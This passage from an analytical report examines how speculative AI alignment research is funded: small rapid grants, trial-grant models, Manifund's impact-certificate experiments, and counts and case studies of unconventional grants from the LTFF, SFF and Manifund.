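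Even a few hundred dollars can be enough for someone who already has an income. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* covers 77 grants that averaged about $650. Most paid for computing or access to commercial models, so that people could run safety tests, train small models or repeat published experiments. Neuronpedia, a website for studying the insides of AI models, got its first $2,500 from Manifund's regrantors. It began as a game and became a set of free tools that, according to Manifund, researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic use. Manifund picked this example because it turned out well, so it shows what is possible with $2,500 but is weak evidence of what usually happens.

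Other work has a minimum size. Dan Hendrycks, a Manifund regrantor, gave $190,000 to a doctoral student and an undergraduate to pay experts for a 3,600-question test of dangerous knowledge in AI models. At about $53 a question, a $25,000 grant would have bought around 470 questions, perhaps enough to find out whether experts could write good ones but not enough for a standard test.

### What the evaluation costs

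If each application takes *h* hours, an hour costs *w*, and the funder accepts a fraction *a* of applications, then the cost of evaluation per grant, including the time spent on rejected applications, is

*hw*/*a*

In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund spent 1.6 to 5.3 hours on each application and accepted about 30% of them. At pay of about $60 an hour, evaluation cost $320 to $1,060 per grant made. That is 6% to 21% of a $5,000 grant, 1% to 4% of a $25,000 grant, and less than 1% of a $150,000 grant. A leading researcher's time may be worth several times that hourly rate, which would make the smallest grants hard to justify with this much scrutiny.

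Large funders examine most grants for longer. Open Philanthropy said a typical investigation took one to three months and required two to ten hours of work from the applicant. A week could be enough for a small or urgent grant, or one to a familiar organization. A $25,000 request from a stranger is small, but most of the work in evaluating it is getting to know the applicant.

Funders can save effort by doing little checking on grants of a few thousand dollars and using the results to decide who gets more. This makes sense only if the results help predict who would use a larger grant well.

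### Ten trials or two full grants

Suppose a fund has $500,000 and cannot tell good ideas from bad ones on paper. One idea in ten is good, and developing an idea properly costs $250,000. If the fund makes two full grants, the chance that at least one goes to a good idea is

1 − 0.9² = 19%

Alternatively, it can pay for ten trials at $25,000 each, see which ones look promising, and give the remaining $250,000 to one of those. Let the trials flag 80% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones. The chance that any given trial ends in a flag is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%, and 8/17, or 47%, of flagged ideas are good. At least one of the ten trials produces a flag 84% of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁰). The fund therefore finds and develops a good idea with probability

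0.84 × 0.47 ≈ 40%

This is twice as good as making two full grants. But suppose the trials are less informative, and flag 30% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. Then only one in seven flagged ideas is good, and the chance of success falls to about 13%, so the fund would have done better to skip the trials.

| Plan | Chance of developing a good idea |
|---|---|
| Two full grants, no trials | 19% |
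| Ten trials that flag 80% of good and 10% of bad ideas, then one full grant | 40% |
| Ten trials that flag 30% of good and 20% of bad ideas, then one full grant | 13% |
| Ten perfect trials, then one full grant | 65% |

The ten trials cost as much as one of the two full grants, so they have to improve the choice of the other enough to make up for the lost grant. If the trials give no useful information, the fund can only pick one idea at random, with at most a 10% chance of success. If they wrongly flag 10% of bad ideas as promising, they must correctly flag about a third of the good ones to match the chance of success from two full grants.

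A fund with good judgment needs trials less. If an evaluator could pick two ideas that each had a 25% chance of being good, two full grants would fund at least one good idea 44% of the time. That is slightly better than the stronger set of trials did with ideas picked blindly.

The fund in the model also wastes some of what it learns. With the better trials, there is a 57% chance that at least one good idea is flagged, but only a 40% chance that the fund then chooses it, because several ideas may be flagged and the fund can pay for only one. Another funder could support the others. In 2023 Manifund's regrantors could not have supported Timaeus for long on their own, but SFF recommended $426,000 for it later that year. Small trials are worth more when their results are public and larger funders read them.

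### Studies of grant size in other fields

Economists and science-policy researchers have compared small and large grants, though not in alignment. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) studied a two-stage program at the US Department of Energy that resembles the model. Companies compete for about $150,000 to try out a technology, and the winners can later apply for about $1m. Howell compared companies that narrowly won the first grant with those that narrowly missed it. Winning raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. The second, larger grants had no comparable effect. Howell concluded that the first grant helped mainly because it paid for a prototype, and that the prestige of winning probably mattered little. The benefit was greatest for companies that were short of money.

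In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie found that Canadian university researchers with larger grants published more and were cited more, but had less impact per dollar. In a 2020 review, *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?*, Kaare Aagaard, Alexander Kladakis and Mathias Nielsen reported that many studies find flat or diminishing returns as grants grow, and that most arguments in the literature favor spreading money more widely.

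These results support small first grants, with two reservations. A Canadian professor already has a salary and an office, so a small grant pays for extra research, whereas an independent alignment researcher may spend most of it on rent. Investors can also see whether a company's prototype works, but many alignment ideas have no equivalent of a prototype.

### Ideas that a small trial can test

A small first grant makes sense when a few months of cheap work would change a sensible reviewer's mind, which is often the case when researchers can try the idea on a small model. For example, one of OpenAI's topics, weak-to-strong generalization, is the study of what happens when a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system, as people may one day have to do. Researchers can test this on a small scale by having a small model supervise a larger one, which costs little and produces a measurable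 result. New interpretability tools, replications of published results, and pilot versions of a safety test also suit trials of $5,000 to $25,000. A success on small models may not carry over to large ones, so the next grant should pay for testing whether it does.

Theoretical work is harder to judge from a trial grant. A trial can test a narrow question, such as whether a proposed definition has an obvious counterexample or whether a particular theorem holds in a simple case, but it can't do much to test a whole program in agent foundations. Six months of output is a poor guide, since a good program may have nothing to show by then and a fluent writer may produce several attractive essays from a bad one. Trials of theoretical work are therefore close to the weaker set of trials in the model, where the fund did better to choose fewer people and support them for longer. A funder could still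 use a small grant to learn whether a theorist works steadily and answers criticism well, but this wouldn't be evidence about the theory.

Some ideas are only expected to work in very large training runs, and others concern abilities that no current system has. A negative result from a cheap trial is almost no evidence against these ideas. The trial may still expose a mistake in the code or the reasoning, but a fund that rejects every idea whose trial fails will discard good ideas along with bad ones.

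Staged funding also depends on a quick second decision. A researcher with a six-month grant who wants money from an S-process round when it ends has to apply almost as soon as the grant begins, before there are any results. A direct grantor could cover the researcher's costs during the gap. Or the fund could set aside the second-stage money in advance and promise to decide within two weeks of receiving the results, which is easier to do for ten known projects than for 600 new ones.

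## Paying for results afterwards: impact certificates

When nobody can judge an idea from a written proposal, a funder can fund a small trial, or wait until the work is finished and pay only for what succeeded. Researchers need money before then, and impact certificates are an attempt to raise it from investors.

### How the mechanism works

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described impact certificates in 2014. Anyone who does something good can issue a certificate for it and sell all or part of it. Participants treat owning the certificate as equivalent to doing the deed, so they should pay what they would, with hindsight, have paid to make the deed happen. In one of his examples, investors pay for work on a malaria vaccine. If the vaccine succeeds, they sell the certificate to a philanthropist who wants to prevent malaria.

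Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2021 that people find it easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be. He wrote this with the team behind Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, which promised to spend its early profits on rewarding projects after they had proved useful. P2P Foundation's *Optimism* reproduces a passage in which he also suggested that projects sell tokens to investors in advance.

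In *Impact Markets*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander favored selling many small shares in a project on the condition that nobody pays unless the total reaches what the project needs. Otherwise investors might put $400,000 toward a factory that costs $500,000 and end up with nothing. After the project ends, a retroactive funder buys the shares if satisfied with the result. The funder no longer has to predict which projects will work, and investors lose their own money on the ones that don't. Alexander thought an ordinary prize, which also pays for results, would on its own mostly encourage cheap projects that people might have done anyway.

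Christiano had already offered certificates to alignment researchers in *Funding for alignment research* (2017). He planned to give about $120,000 that year for independent work, at $10,000 a month, and expected it to go to unusual topics or to people with unusual backgrounds. When a contract ended, the researcher could ask what he would have paid for the work in hindsight, then sell him up to half the credit at that price. In his example, Alice receives $60,000 for six months, he values her results at $300,000, and she sells 30% of the credit for $90,000. She risks nothing, because he has already paid her for the six months. His page lists three early awards, totaling $40,000, but no sales of credit.

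### What a successful project is worth

In 2024 Manifund ran an impact market for ACX Grants, Alexander's grant program. The retroactive funders were supposed to work out what grant they would have made at the start and divide it by the chance of success they would have given the project then. Alexander's example, which Manifund quoted in its announcement, was an AI safety conference. If the Long-Term Future Fund would have given the proposal $20,000 and thought it had a 50% chance of going well, then after a successful conference the fund should pay

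$20,000 / 0.5 = $40,000

Over many such projects, the fund spends the same amount either way. It can make two $20,000 grants and expect one success, or buy one success for $40,000.

Investors profit when they know something the fund doesn't. Suppose an investor buys all the shares for $20,000 and believes, correctly, that the conference has an 80% chance of going well. Her expected payment is 0.8 × $40,000 = $32,000, or 60% more than she put in. An investor who agrees with the fund's estimate of 50% expects to get back $20,000, with nothing extra for the risk or the wait. One person who had discussed the rule with Alexander worried that investors might not realize this.

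The rule also gives the investor almost all of the gain from better judgment. In his design post, Alexander imagined many malaria charities that each need $1m, of which one in four succeeds. A funder choosing at random spends $4m per success, while an investor who picks winners half the time spends $2m. Any price between $2m and $4m leaves both better off, but the 2024 rule sets it at $1m / 0.25 = $4m. Founders who keep some of their shares also take part of the gain. Alexander was torn about this. A chance to get rich would attract talented founders, but charitable projects would cost twice as much if founders usually kept half their shares.

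The rule is hard to apply to long shots. Suppose an idea costs $10,000 to test and the funder sees a 1% chance of a result worth $100,000. The expected value is $1,000, so the funder would make no grant, and there is no grant to divide by 1%. A reader put a case like this to Manifund. A defender of the market replied that the funder should pay the full $100,000 if the idea worked, but added that each funder might handle it differently. An investor who saw a 20% chance of success would invest at that price, since she could expect $20,000 back. But if the funder decided it owed nothing because it would never have made the grant, she would lose everything even if the idea worked. The reader was uncomfortable that people were investing without knowing which approach the funder would take. Most speculative alignment work that needs certificates would be in this position, because a funder that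 liked the odds could have made a grant.

### The experiments

| Experiment | Theme | Investors' money | Projects | Later payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACX mini-grants, 2023 | Forecasting | $33,220 | 18 | About $31,000 |
| Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest | Essays on AI | None reported | Few entries through Manifund | None of them won |
| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | Tools and events for a prediction-market site | Less than hoped | 12 | $16,000 |
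| ChinaTalk essay contest, 2024 | Predictions about China | None | Fewer entries than hoped | $6,000 offered in prizes |
| ACX Grants market, 2024 | Almost anything | About $50,000 | 12 | None announced |

Only one of the two ACX markets, the mini-grants, reached the final payment. Alexander promised at least $20,000 for successful projects. Investors bought about three-quarters of the shares, at prices that valued all 18 projects together at about $45,000. Six months later, five judges estimated what each project was worth, and Alexander used the median. The medians added up to $21,125, and only one project had made money for its investor. Alexander and Austin Chen then paid an extra $10,000 for two projects they especially liked, which raised the number of profitable projects to three, as Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten. The final payments came to about 69 cents for each dollar of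 the original valuation, including the shares that founders had kept.

The best investment was a university course on rationality and effective altruism. One person had bought all its shares for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500, 25 times as much. The course was only marginally related to forecasting, the market's theme, so an investor who kept to that theme might well have passed it over. Its founder had sold every share, so he was owed none of the $7,500. Alexander regretted this and offered to help with his other expenses.

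Investors and judges often disagreed. The best-funded project spent $8,000 subsidizing bets on Polymarket, a prediction market that already had plenty of bets, and the judges struggled to see the benefit. Nobody invested in The Base Rate Times, a news-style page of forecasts, because its founder had valued it at $20,000. He built it anyway with his own money, and the judges valued it at $6,000. An ordinary grant would have suited him better. Alexander gave the whole trial 4 out of 10.

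One case is directly relevant to speculative work. Devansh Mehta was still building an impact market for investigative journalism in India when the judges met. Four of the five judges suggested fairly small sums, but Marcus Abramovitch suggested $50,000, more than twice what the others assigned to all 18 projects combined. The median was $1,000. Alexander admitted that the judges had fallen back on the ordinary suspicion of strange and very ambitious plans, which certificates were meant to avoid. He let Mehta and his main investor choose between $1,000 immediately and whatever the finished project turned out to be worth, up to $10,000.

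The certificates for Open Philanthropy's essay contest failed earlier in the process. Manifund did not secure an official partnership in time and received few entries, none of which won. The Manifold Community Fund tried monthly valuations and an automated trader that was always ready to buy or sell shares. Its prices were too high, partly because nobody could bet against a project without already owning shares in it. The best projects had received no money from investors, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

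### The 2024 ACX market

ACX Grants gave $1.35m directly to 33 projects in 2024 and offered the projects it turned down a place on the impact market. By March, about 140 applicants had qualified and expressed interest, but only 44 had completed the paperwork. Five possible buyers were also interested: the next round of ACX Grants, SFF, the LTFF and two other parts of EA Funds. Any profits had to go to charity.

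Investors funded 12 projects, paying about $50,000 for roughly a quarter of the shares. To break even overall, they would need the buyers to value the 12 projects at about $200,000. Much of the money did not come from people hoping for a profit. Halfway through, Manifund found 24 volunteers to invest $500 each of a donor's money, and the donor gave one of them another $5,000 after reading his careful comments. Those budgets totaled $17,000, equal to about a third of the market. Some of the volunteers strongly disliked being told to look for profits.

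The buyers were supposed to decide in 2025. That October, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he hadn't "gotten to the impact certificates yet". He may have meant paying the 2024 investors or opening a new market. As of December 2026, he does not appear to have announced any payments, so nobody can calculate the investors' returns.

Very little of this was alignment research. The organizers excluded AI safety projects from the 2023 trial. Manifund named three of the 12 projects funded in 2024, and the only one about AI was an online game in which players try to tell a language model from a person. The other two were a legal campaign for chickens and a platform to help migrants start small businesses.

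Alexander had expected the market to attract more AI safety work. In a December 2023 post, which the archive page *impact market* preserves, he explained that such projects were more likely to end up on the market because he hesitated to fund them himself. He found them hard to judge and might have conflicts of interest. But the organizers also planned to remove any project that might do severe harm, and they thought AI safety projects were especially likely to carry that risk. Alexander did make two direct alignment grants that year, $40,000 to participants in a workshop and $59,000 to Apart Research, both listed on Astral Codex Ten. Together they came to nearly twice what investors paid for all 12 projects on the market.

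### Harm that investors don't pay for

A certificate's price can't fall below zero. If a project does great damage, its investors lose only what they paid, and other people bear the harm. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* argues that this makes it profitable to fund projects that are likely to do more harm than good.

Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing $1m worth of good and a 90% chance of doing $500,000 worth of harm. On average it makes the world $350,000 worse off. Its certificates will sell for $1m if it succeeds and for nothing if it fails, so they are worth $100,000 today. If the project costs $50,000, investors can expect to double their money. Allowing people to bet against the project doesn't help, because anyone who sells the certificates short for less than $100,000 will lose money on average.

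The Impact Markets team, three people who ran an early marketplace for certificates, answered that prizes already work this way and don't routinely cause catastrophes. Anyone with money and a large following can already promise to reward a dangerous experiment. The team could also remove certificates from its website or shut the site down. It proposed that buyers reward only projects that looked good and safe before they began, an idea it called "attributed impact".

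These answers are good for a small market with a few responsible buyers, but weaker for the large, open market proponents hope for, where one careless buyer might make a dangerous project profitable. Attributed impact also brings back some of the work certificates were supposed to remove, since buyers have to work out how risky a project looked before anyone knew the outcome.

Readers suggested requiring founders to put down a deposit, which they would lose if the project did harm, or to buy insurance against such harm. But an independent researcher who needs $25,000 for rent is unlikely to have money for a deposit, and insurers would struggle to price a harm that has never happened.

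### Waiting for a buyer

Investors also have to trust that someone will buy. The funders in the 2024 round had expressed interest but made no binding commitment. Alexander said he trusted them to pay what they thought a project was worth, and advised anyone who didn't trust them not to take part. In 2023 he kept his own promise and paid well over the minimum.

Doubt about whether the fund will still be buying can make an investment not worth making. The investor who gave the conference an 80% chance expected $32,000 for her $20,000. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that the fund will still be buying, her expected payment falls to $16,000, which is less than she would invest. A buyer can also disappear without acting in bad faith. Alexander pointed out in his design post that a foundation might get a more cautious director or lose interest in malaria. The LTFF, one of the five possible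 buyers in 2024, closed two years later.

His preferred solution was to have many buyers with a lot of money, so that no single buyer mattered much. A fixed pot of prize money is easier to promise, but it creates another risk. If investors put $10m into projects competing for $1m in prizes, they will get back ten cents on the dollar on average, however good the projects are.

The wait is longer for alignment research. One reader noticed a request for graduate school funding on the 2024 market and wondered what funders could learn about the degree's value in a single year. Five or ten years might be enough. But if the investor in the earlier example could make 10% a year elsewhere, her $20,000 would grow to about $32,200 in five years, slightly more than the $32,000 she expects from the certificate, so she would gain nothing from her better judgment. Funders may still disagree about theoretical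 work even then, and Buterin's argument is much weaker if hindsight doesn't settle the question.

In principle, early investors can sell to others instead of waiting. This requires buyers willing to study the project and make an offer, and Manifund saw very little trading after the first sales. Small investments earn too little to justify much study. A $500 investment with an expected return of 60% has an expected profit of $300, which covers five hours of work at $60 an hour, and in the 2024 market investors had to give that profit to charity.

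Retroactive funding has operated on a much larger scale outside alignment. Optimism completed four rounds worth more than $100m in total, according to *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding*. Owocki's *Retroactive Funding* (2026), an enthusiastic account on the website of the crypto funding platform Gitcoin, still lists three unsolved problems: a bias toward established projects, the quality of evaluation, and the gap between doing the work and getting paid. More money has therefore not removed the problems that would matter most to an unknown alignment researcher.

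### Chen's verdict and the for-profit alternative

Austin Chen founded Manifund largely to create impact markets. In 2026 he offered to lead a session on them at a conference where Christiano, Alexander and Oliver Habryka were among the speakers, and nobody signed up. He recounted this in *What happened to impact markets?* and concluded that Manifund's plan to prove the idea through small trials had failed. At that scale, the benefits didn't justify the added complexity, and few people had the skills of a good early investor.

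Chen still thinks impact markets are the best known way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, and he hopes that AI will make unusual assets cheaper to value. Manifund plans to start with demonstrations that use imaginary money and to publish its own estimates of what projects are worth.

For now, he suggests that many founders should start companies. A small funder such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund can buy shares at the start, and if the company does good work, a large funder such as Coefficient Giving can pay it a prize, become a customer or invest at a higher price. The early funder profits, as with a certificate, but the founders can rely on ordinary company law and don't have to explain a new financial instrument.

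This solves the legal and practical problems, but a company still needs a large funder willing to pay for results. Its shares can't fall below zero either, so its investors have the same reason to ignore harm. A company can sell a tool for testing AI models, but a theorist studying idealized agents has nothing to sell. Investors may also push a company toward whatever customers will pay for. Chen also acknowledges that much of the best AI safety work takes place in charities, which can't sell shares.

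Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) works out what Timaeus's first backers might have earned as investors. A reader of the piece suggested a simpler scheme. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and a large one later gives it $500,000, then $50,000 of the larger grant should go back to the small funder. SFF's speculation grants and the direct grants at Lightcone Commons already work in roughly this way, so nobody has to wait for the research to succeed. Unlike those grants, though, a certificate could eventually reward someone who was right when all the other evaluators were wrong.

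There is no evidence so far that certificates have changed which alignment ideas researchers test. Investors in the two ACX markets spent about $83,000 in total, about as much as two average LTFF grants, and almost none of it is known to have gone to alignment. Manifund wrote in 2024 that it had not yet found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. Alexander's ordinary grants have done more for strange alignment ideas. In 2025, for example, he gave $5,000 to a project that would use AI to write about five thousand novels in which AI turns out well, in case training future models on them improved the models' behavior.

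## Which unconventional alignment ideas got money

Between May 2023 and March 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund gave a theorist $200,000 to study how minds divide the world into concepts, and $500 toward a student's laptop. Both grants appear in the same published table, but only the first is speculative alignment work, so measuring how much money unconventional ideas receive requires going through such tables row by row.

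### A rule for counting

A grant counts if it pays for research on an identifiable idea for making AI systems do what people intend, and if no major laboratory or large funder was openly backing that line of work at the time. Grants for training, events, policy work or career changes do not count, even if the recipient has unconventional interests.

The condition about other backers excludes most of the technical research. More than a fifth of the rows in the LTFF's table mention interpretability, which several laboratories were already pursuing. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explained that the fund had set a higher standard for funding mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network, because researchers could now find money and jobs for it elsewhere. They hoped this would encourage work on other research agendas. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research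 Areas* (2025) is a useful guide to the mainstream that year, describing 21 kinds of technical safety research the funder wanted to support.

A project's classification can depend on the date of the grant. Timaeus counts as unconventional in the LTFF's table, which lists a $100,000 grant from April 2024, but not in SFF's 2025 round. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $1,557,000 for it in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*.

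Borderline grants go into a wider count. Some paid for an unusual idea that was close to what laboratories were doing, and others paid for a program built around such ideas. A few recipients described their work too briefly to show whether it was unconventional. The selections and totals below are this report's own. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| List | Narrow count | Added in the wider count |
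|---|---|---|
| LTFF, May 2023 to March 2024 | John Wentworth, 200; Timaeus, 100; Samuel Brown on preventing AI from locking in today's values, 82; an anonymous pair on measuring human disempowerment, 53; Cole Wyeth on idealized agents that reason about themselves, 50; Zachary Furman, 40, and Garrett Baker, 18, on singular learning theory; Scott Viteri on training for prosocial behavior, 10 | PIBBSS, 104; collective human intelligence, 90; sparse autoencoders (two grants), 76; separable parts of language models, 72; theories of modularity (two), 64; "more speculative" interpretability, 40; how optimizing a flawed measure goes wrong (two), 30; active inference, 7; a workshop on "boundaries", 5 |
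| SFF, 2025 | Eisenstat Research Program, 593; John Wentworth, 258; Agent Foundations Field Network (two), 244; David Lorell, 230; James Payor, 202; Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, 140 | PIBBSS, 1,014; Alignment in Complex Systems, 706; Topos Institute, 220; Meaning Alignment Institute, 149; Live Theory, 128; Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, 85; Compassion in Machine Learning, 83 |
| Manifund, 2025 cycle | Acausal research (four), 80; standalone world-models, 40 | Compassion in Machine Learning (two), 30; PIBBSS, 25; Groundless Alignment Residency, 15; systems that "give a damn" (two), 12; virtue ethics and training, 10; Ambitious AI Alignment Seminar, 5 |

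| List | All grants | Narrow count | Wider count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | 122 grants, $4.63m | 8 grants (7%), $553,000 (12%) | 20 grants (16%), $1.04m (22%) |
| SFF | 88 recommendations, $34.33m | 7 (8%), $1.67m (5%) | 14 (16%), $4.05m (12%) |
| Manifund | 146 grants, $2.0m | 5 (3%), $120,000 (6%) | 13 (9%), $217,000 (11%) |

The LTFF spent the largest share of its money on speculative work, while SFF spent the most on it in dollars. Even on the wider count, speculative work received less than a quarter of the money on each of the three lists.

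The lists are so short that a single grant or classification can change the shares a lot. Without Wentworth's grant, the LTFF's share of dollars under the narrow count would fall from 12% to 8%. PIBBSS, which runs fellowships comparing intelligent behavior in nature and in machines, is a borderline case in all three lists. Adding PIBBSS alone to SFF's narrow count would raise its share from 5% to 8%.

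The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) figures are also the least certain, because the fund usually publishes only a project's name and the words "general support". Classifying its recommendations requires some knowledge of the people involved. Both counts leave out the $902,000 that SFF recommended for Medronho and Missing Measures, whose names reveal little about their work.

### Four ideas and their first funders

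| Idea | First known payment for it | Who decided | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions (John Wentworth) | $30,000 from the LTFF, November 2019 | A committee | Not published |
| Singular learning theory (Timaeus) | $143,000 from Manifund regrantors, 2023 | Evan Hubinger gave $100,000 on his own; three others added to it | Not published; Manifund expected regrants to take under two weeks |
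| Standalone world-models (Thane Ruthenis) | $40,000 through Manifund, November 2025 | Thomas Larsen alone | About two months after Ruthenis published the plan |
| Language-model tools for alignment researchers (Logan Smith) | $40,000 from the LTFF, 2023 | A committee | Not published |

### John Wentworth's natural abstractions

Wentworth studies why people describe the world in terms of things like trees and temperatures rather than individual atoms. In a box of gas, for example, a thermometer in any corner gives nearly the same reading, so every part of the gas carries information about the temperature. Once someone knows the temperature, studying the molecules in one corner tells them almost nothing more about the molecules in another.

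The theory turns this into a definition. If *X*₁ to *X*ₙ are the parts of a system and *Λ* is a summary of it, the parts should be independent once the summary is known:

P(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ | *Λ*) = P(*X*₁ | *Λ*) × … × P(*X*ₙ | *Λ*)

The summary should also contain only information that the parts share. Wentworth hypothesizes that very different kinds of efficient minds will find the same summaries, because the world itself has this structure. If so, researchers might find a human concept inside an AI system and direct the system's planning toward it. If the hypothesis is wrong, a system may think in concepts that have no human equivalent, and the method would have no target.

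Wentworth's earliest known grant, listed in Long-Term Future Fund (2019), paid for work on a theory of abstraction tested against real systems. The fund had made him at least one more grant by late 2021, when Evan Hubinger, then one of its managers, recommended $50,000 for six months of open-ended research. According to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, a private donor paid the $50,000 because the managers believed such general work might fall outside what their charity could support. Wentworth's reputation also helped an apprentice get $45,000 for nine months. Oliver Habryka had little information about the apprentice but approved the grant because he was excited about more people working with Wentworth.

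The LTFF gave Wentworth $200,000 in January 2024, and in 2025 SFF recommended $258,000 for him and $230,000 for his collaborator David Lorell. Six years after his first grant, Wentworth still relied on this group of funders. No laboratory or large funder is known to have taken over the work, which still counts as speculative.

### Timaeus and singular learning theory

A neural network can often produce the same behavior with many different settings of its internal numbers, or weights. Singular learning theory studies the shape of these sets of equally good settings. For an idealized learner that has seen *n* examples, the theory scores each region of possible settings by

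*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*

Here *L* is the average error in the region, and *λ*, the learning coefficient, measures how complex its solutions are. The learner settles in the region with the lowest *F*. Suppose a simple solution has *L* = 0.10 and *λ* = 10, and a more accurate but more complex one has *L* = 0.09 and *λ* = 30. With few examples, the simple solution has the lower *F*. The two values are equal at about 20,000 examples, and after that the learner switches to the complex solution.

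Timaeus's founders wanted to know whether real networks make similar jumps during training, and whether each jump forms a recognizable mechanism inside the network. If so, researchers could watch a capability or a goal as it forms, which may be easier than analyzing a finished model. The founders called this approach developmental interpretability.

Their first proposal, on Manifund, described a six-month test. They would look for jumps in two kinds of model that other researchers had studied closely, then check whether the models' internal structures changed at the same moments. They promised papers and a confidential assessment of whether the method could speed up dangerous capabilities. They had no other funding yet but had applied to Lightspeed and SFF.

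Timaeus wrote in its first progress report that it had been unclear whether anyone could estimate the theory's main quantities for large networks, or whether the theory's predictions held for realistic language models. In a later request for more money, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus claimed that the work Manifund supported had validated the approach.

Funders were persuaded quickly. SFF recommended $426,000 in late 2023, the LTFF followed in 2024, and Open Philanthropy's grants came less than two years after the regrants. By then Timaeus was advertising research jobs at $70,000 to $140,000 a year. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now invites proposals on related questions, and its *Learning Theory* covers how training shapes the way models behave in new situations.

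### Thane Ruthenis's world-models

Ruthenis doesn't think researchers will solve alignment for general agents in time. He wants to build something easier, a detailed model of the world that has no goals and that people can read. If the model were good enough, people could use it to look up how to interpret other AI systems or align them.

*Research Agenda*, which Ruthenis published in September 2025, proposes to find the shortest description of a huge, varied body of data, written in a language that people understand, such as Python. A short description avoids repetition, for example by defining a cell once and using that definition wherever cells appear. Ruthenis argues that the description would therefore be organized in levels, with each definition simple given the ones before it. An ordinary neural network would fit poorly in such a description, which would have to include every one of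 the network's weights.

Ruthenis divides the task into three problems. A program must learn an abstraction from examples, which is close to Wentworth's research. It must recognize a familiar abstraction in a new form. It must also cut raw data into suitable examples, which is hard without already knowing the abstractions. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about this last step.

One reader of *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* objected that the plan needs a revolution in program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that explain data. A supportive commenter on Manifund thought Ruthenis was a good person to try it, but was only weakly confident in that judgment and preferred experiments to theory.

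An earlier proposal by Ruthenis on Manifund asked for $22,500 to $180,000 to derive abstractions from fundamental physics. It does not appear to have received enough to start, and his 2025 plan no longer depends on that approach. The new plan needed only $40,000 for a year because he lived somewhere cheap and required little computing. He expected that only the LTFF would fund him and worried that its priorities might change. Larsen gave him the full $40,000 in November 2025, and the LTFF closed nine months later.

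Outsiders can't easily judge Ruthenis's progress. He believes it is very promising, but acknowledges that nobody could define a clear measure of it. In late 2023 he expected solid intermediate results by the end of 2025. In his latest update on Manifund, he is still working on the first of five steps, a mathematical definition of a well-structured world-model. He gives himself a 50% chance of having the necessary theory by the end of 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2028. He also says the plan might fail because the search for the world-model might itself become a dangerous optimizer, or because finding a practical algorithm might require a breakthrough as large as deep learning.

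### Logan Smith's change of direction

The LTFF gave Smith $40,000 to build language-model tools that would give alignment researchers feedback and help them write. He appears to have put this idea aside. By October 2023 the fund was paying him another $40,000 to work on sparse autoencoders, and that work produced the results his team became known for.

An artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the activity of many neurons as a short list of features from a very large dictionary. Many of these features match ideas that people recognize.

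Anthropic published similar work at about the same time. Linch Zhang, who wrote up the grant, considered the research on sparse autoencoders among the most meaningful advances of 2023. He believed Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers. A senior figure in the field strongly disagreed with the credit Zhang gave these researchers and thought only Anthropic's results were strong enough for others to build on. Zhang admitted he lacked the expertise to settle the matter.

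The tools themselves were hardly speculative, since OpenAI was also trying to use AI to help with alignment research. A clearer example of a speculative idea is a $30,000 grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019). It supported Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's research on self-reference, which used abstract branches of mathematics such as topos theory. Four years later he was on Timaeus's founding team, working on a different idea.

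Both researchers dropped the original idea and moved to work that funders liked better. Grants to individuals are partly bets on the person, and the LTFF's managers sometimes openly treated them that way. For example, they paid Gabriel Mukobi's tuition at Stanford even though some managers doubted his research directions.

### What speed explains

Timaeus is the best example of why fast grants can matter. Manifund's regrantors paid before SFF and Lightspeed had decided, so the founders could begin the six-month test. But both slower funders already had the application, and SFF later recommended three times as much money. The early money probably let the research start some months sooner, though it is less likely to have been necessary for the research to happen.

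SFF's rounds are slow, yet it gave more to ideas in the narrow count than the other two funders combined. Its speculation grants pay some people early. Individual grantors had awarded Wentworth $200,000 and Payor $210,000 before the 2025 round ended. For the seven projects in the narrow count, early awards equaled 38% of the sum later recommended, compared with 22% for the whole round. This difference doesn't show that fast money favors unconventional ideas, because small projects in general received a larger share of their money early. Among the 50 projects with recommendations of $300,000 or less, early awards equaled 47% of the sum recommended.

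### What decentralization explains

Larsen's grant to Ruthenis is a clear example of one person backing an idea that others had passed over. According to his public record, Larsen has given $100,000 to four projects since 2025, including $80,000 to the two ideas in Manifund's narrow count. Of the fourteen regrantors who made grants in that cycle, only two others contributed to either idea. If Larsen had chosen projects the way his colleagues did, Manifund's narrow share might have been 2% instead of 6%.

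Letting individuals choose grants on their own can lead to unusual ones, but it doesn't do so reliably. Manifund's regrantors, who needed nobody's agreement, gave a smaller share of their grants to speculative work than the LTFF's committee did.

The LTFF tended to approve a grant when one manager was very excited about it and the others were neutral, on the theory that strong individual enthusiasm is better than mild agreement at finding big successes. Zhang and colleagues described a vote on Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for the field. The grant passed because the manager in charge strongly supported it, although two others who had looked closely were unconvinced.

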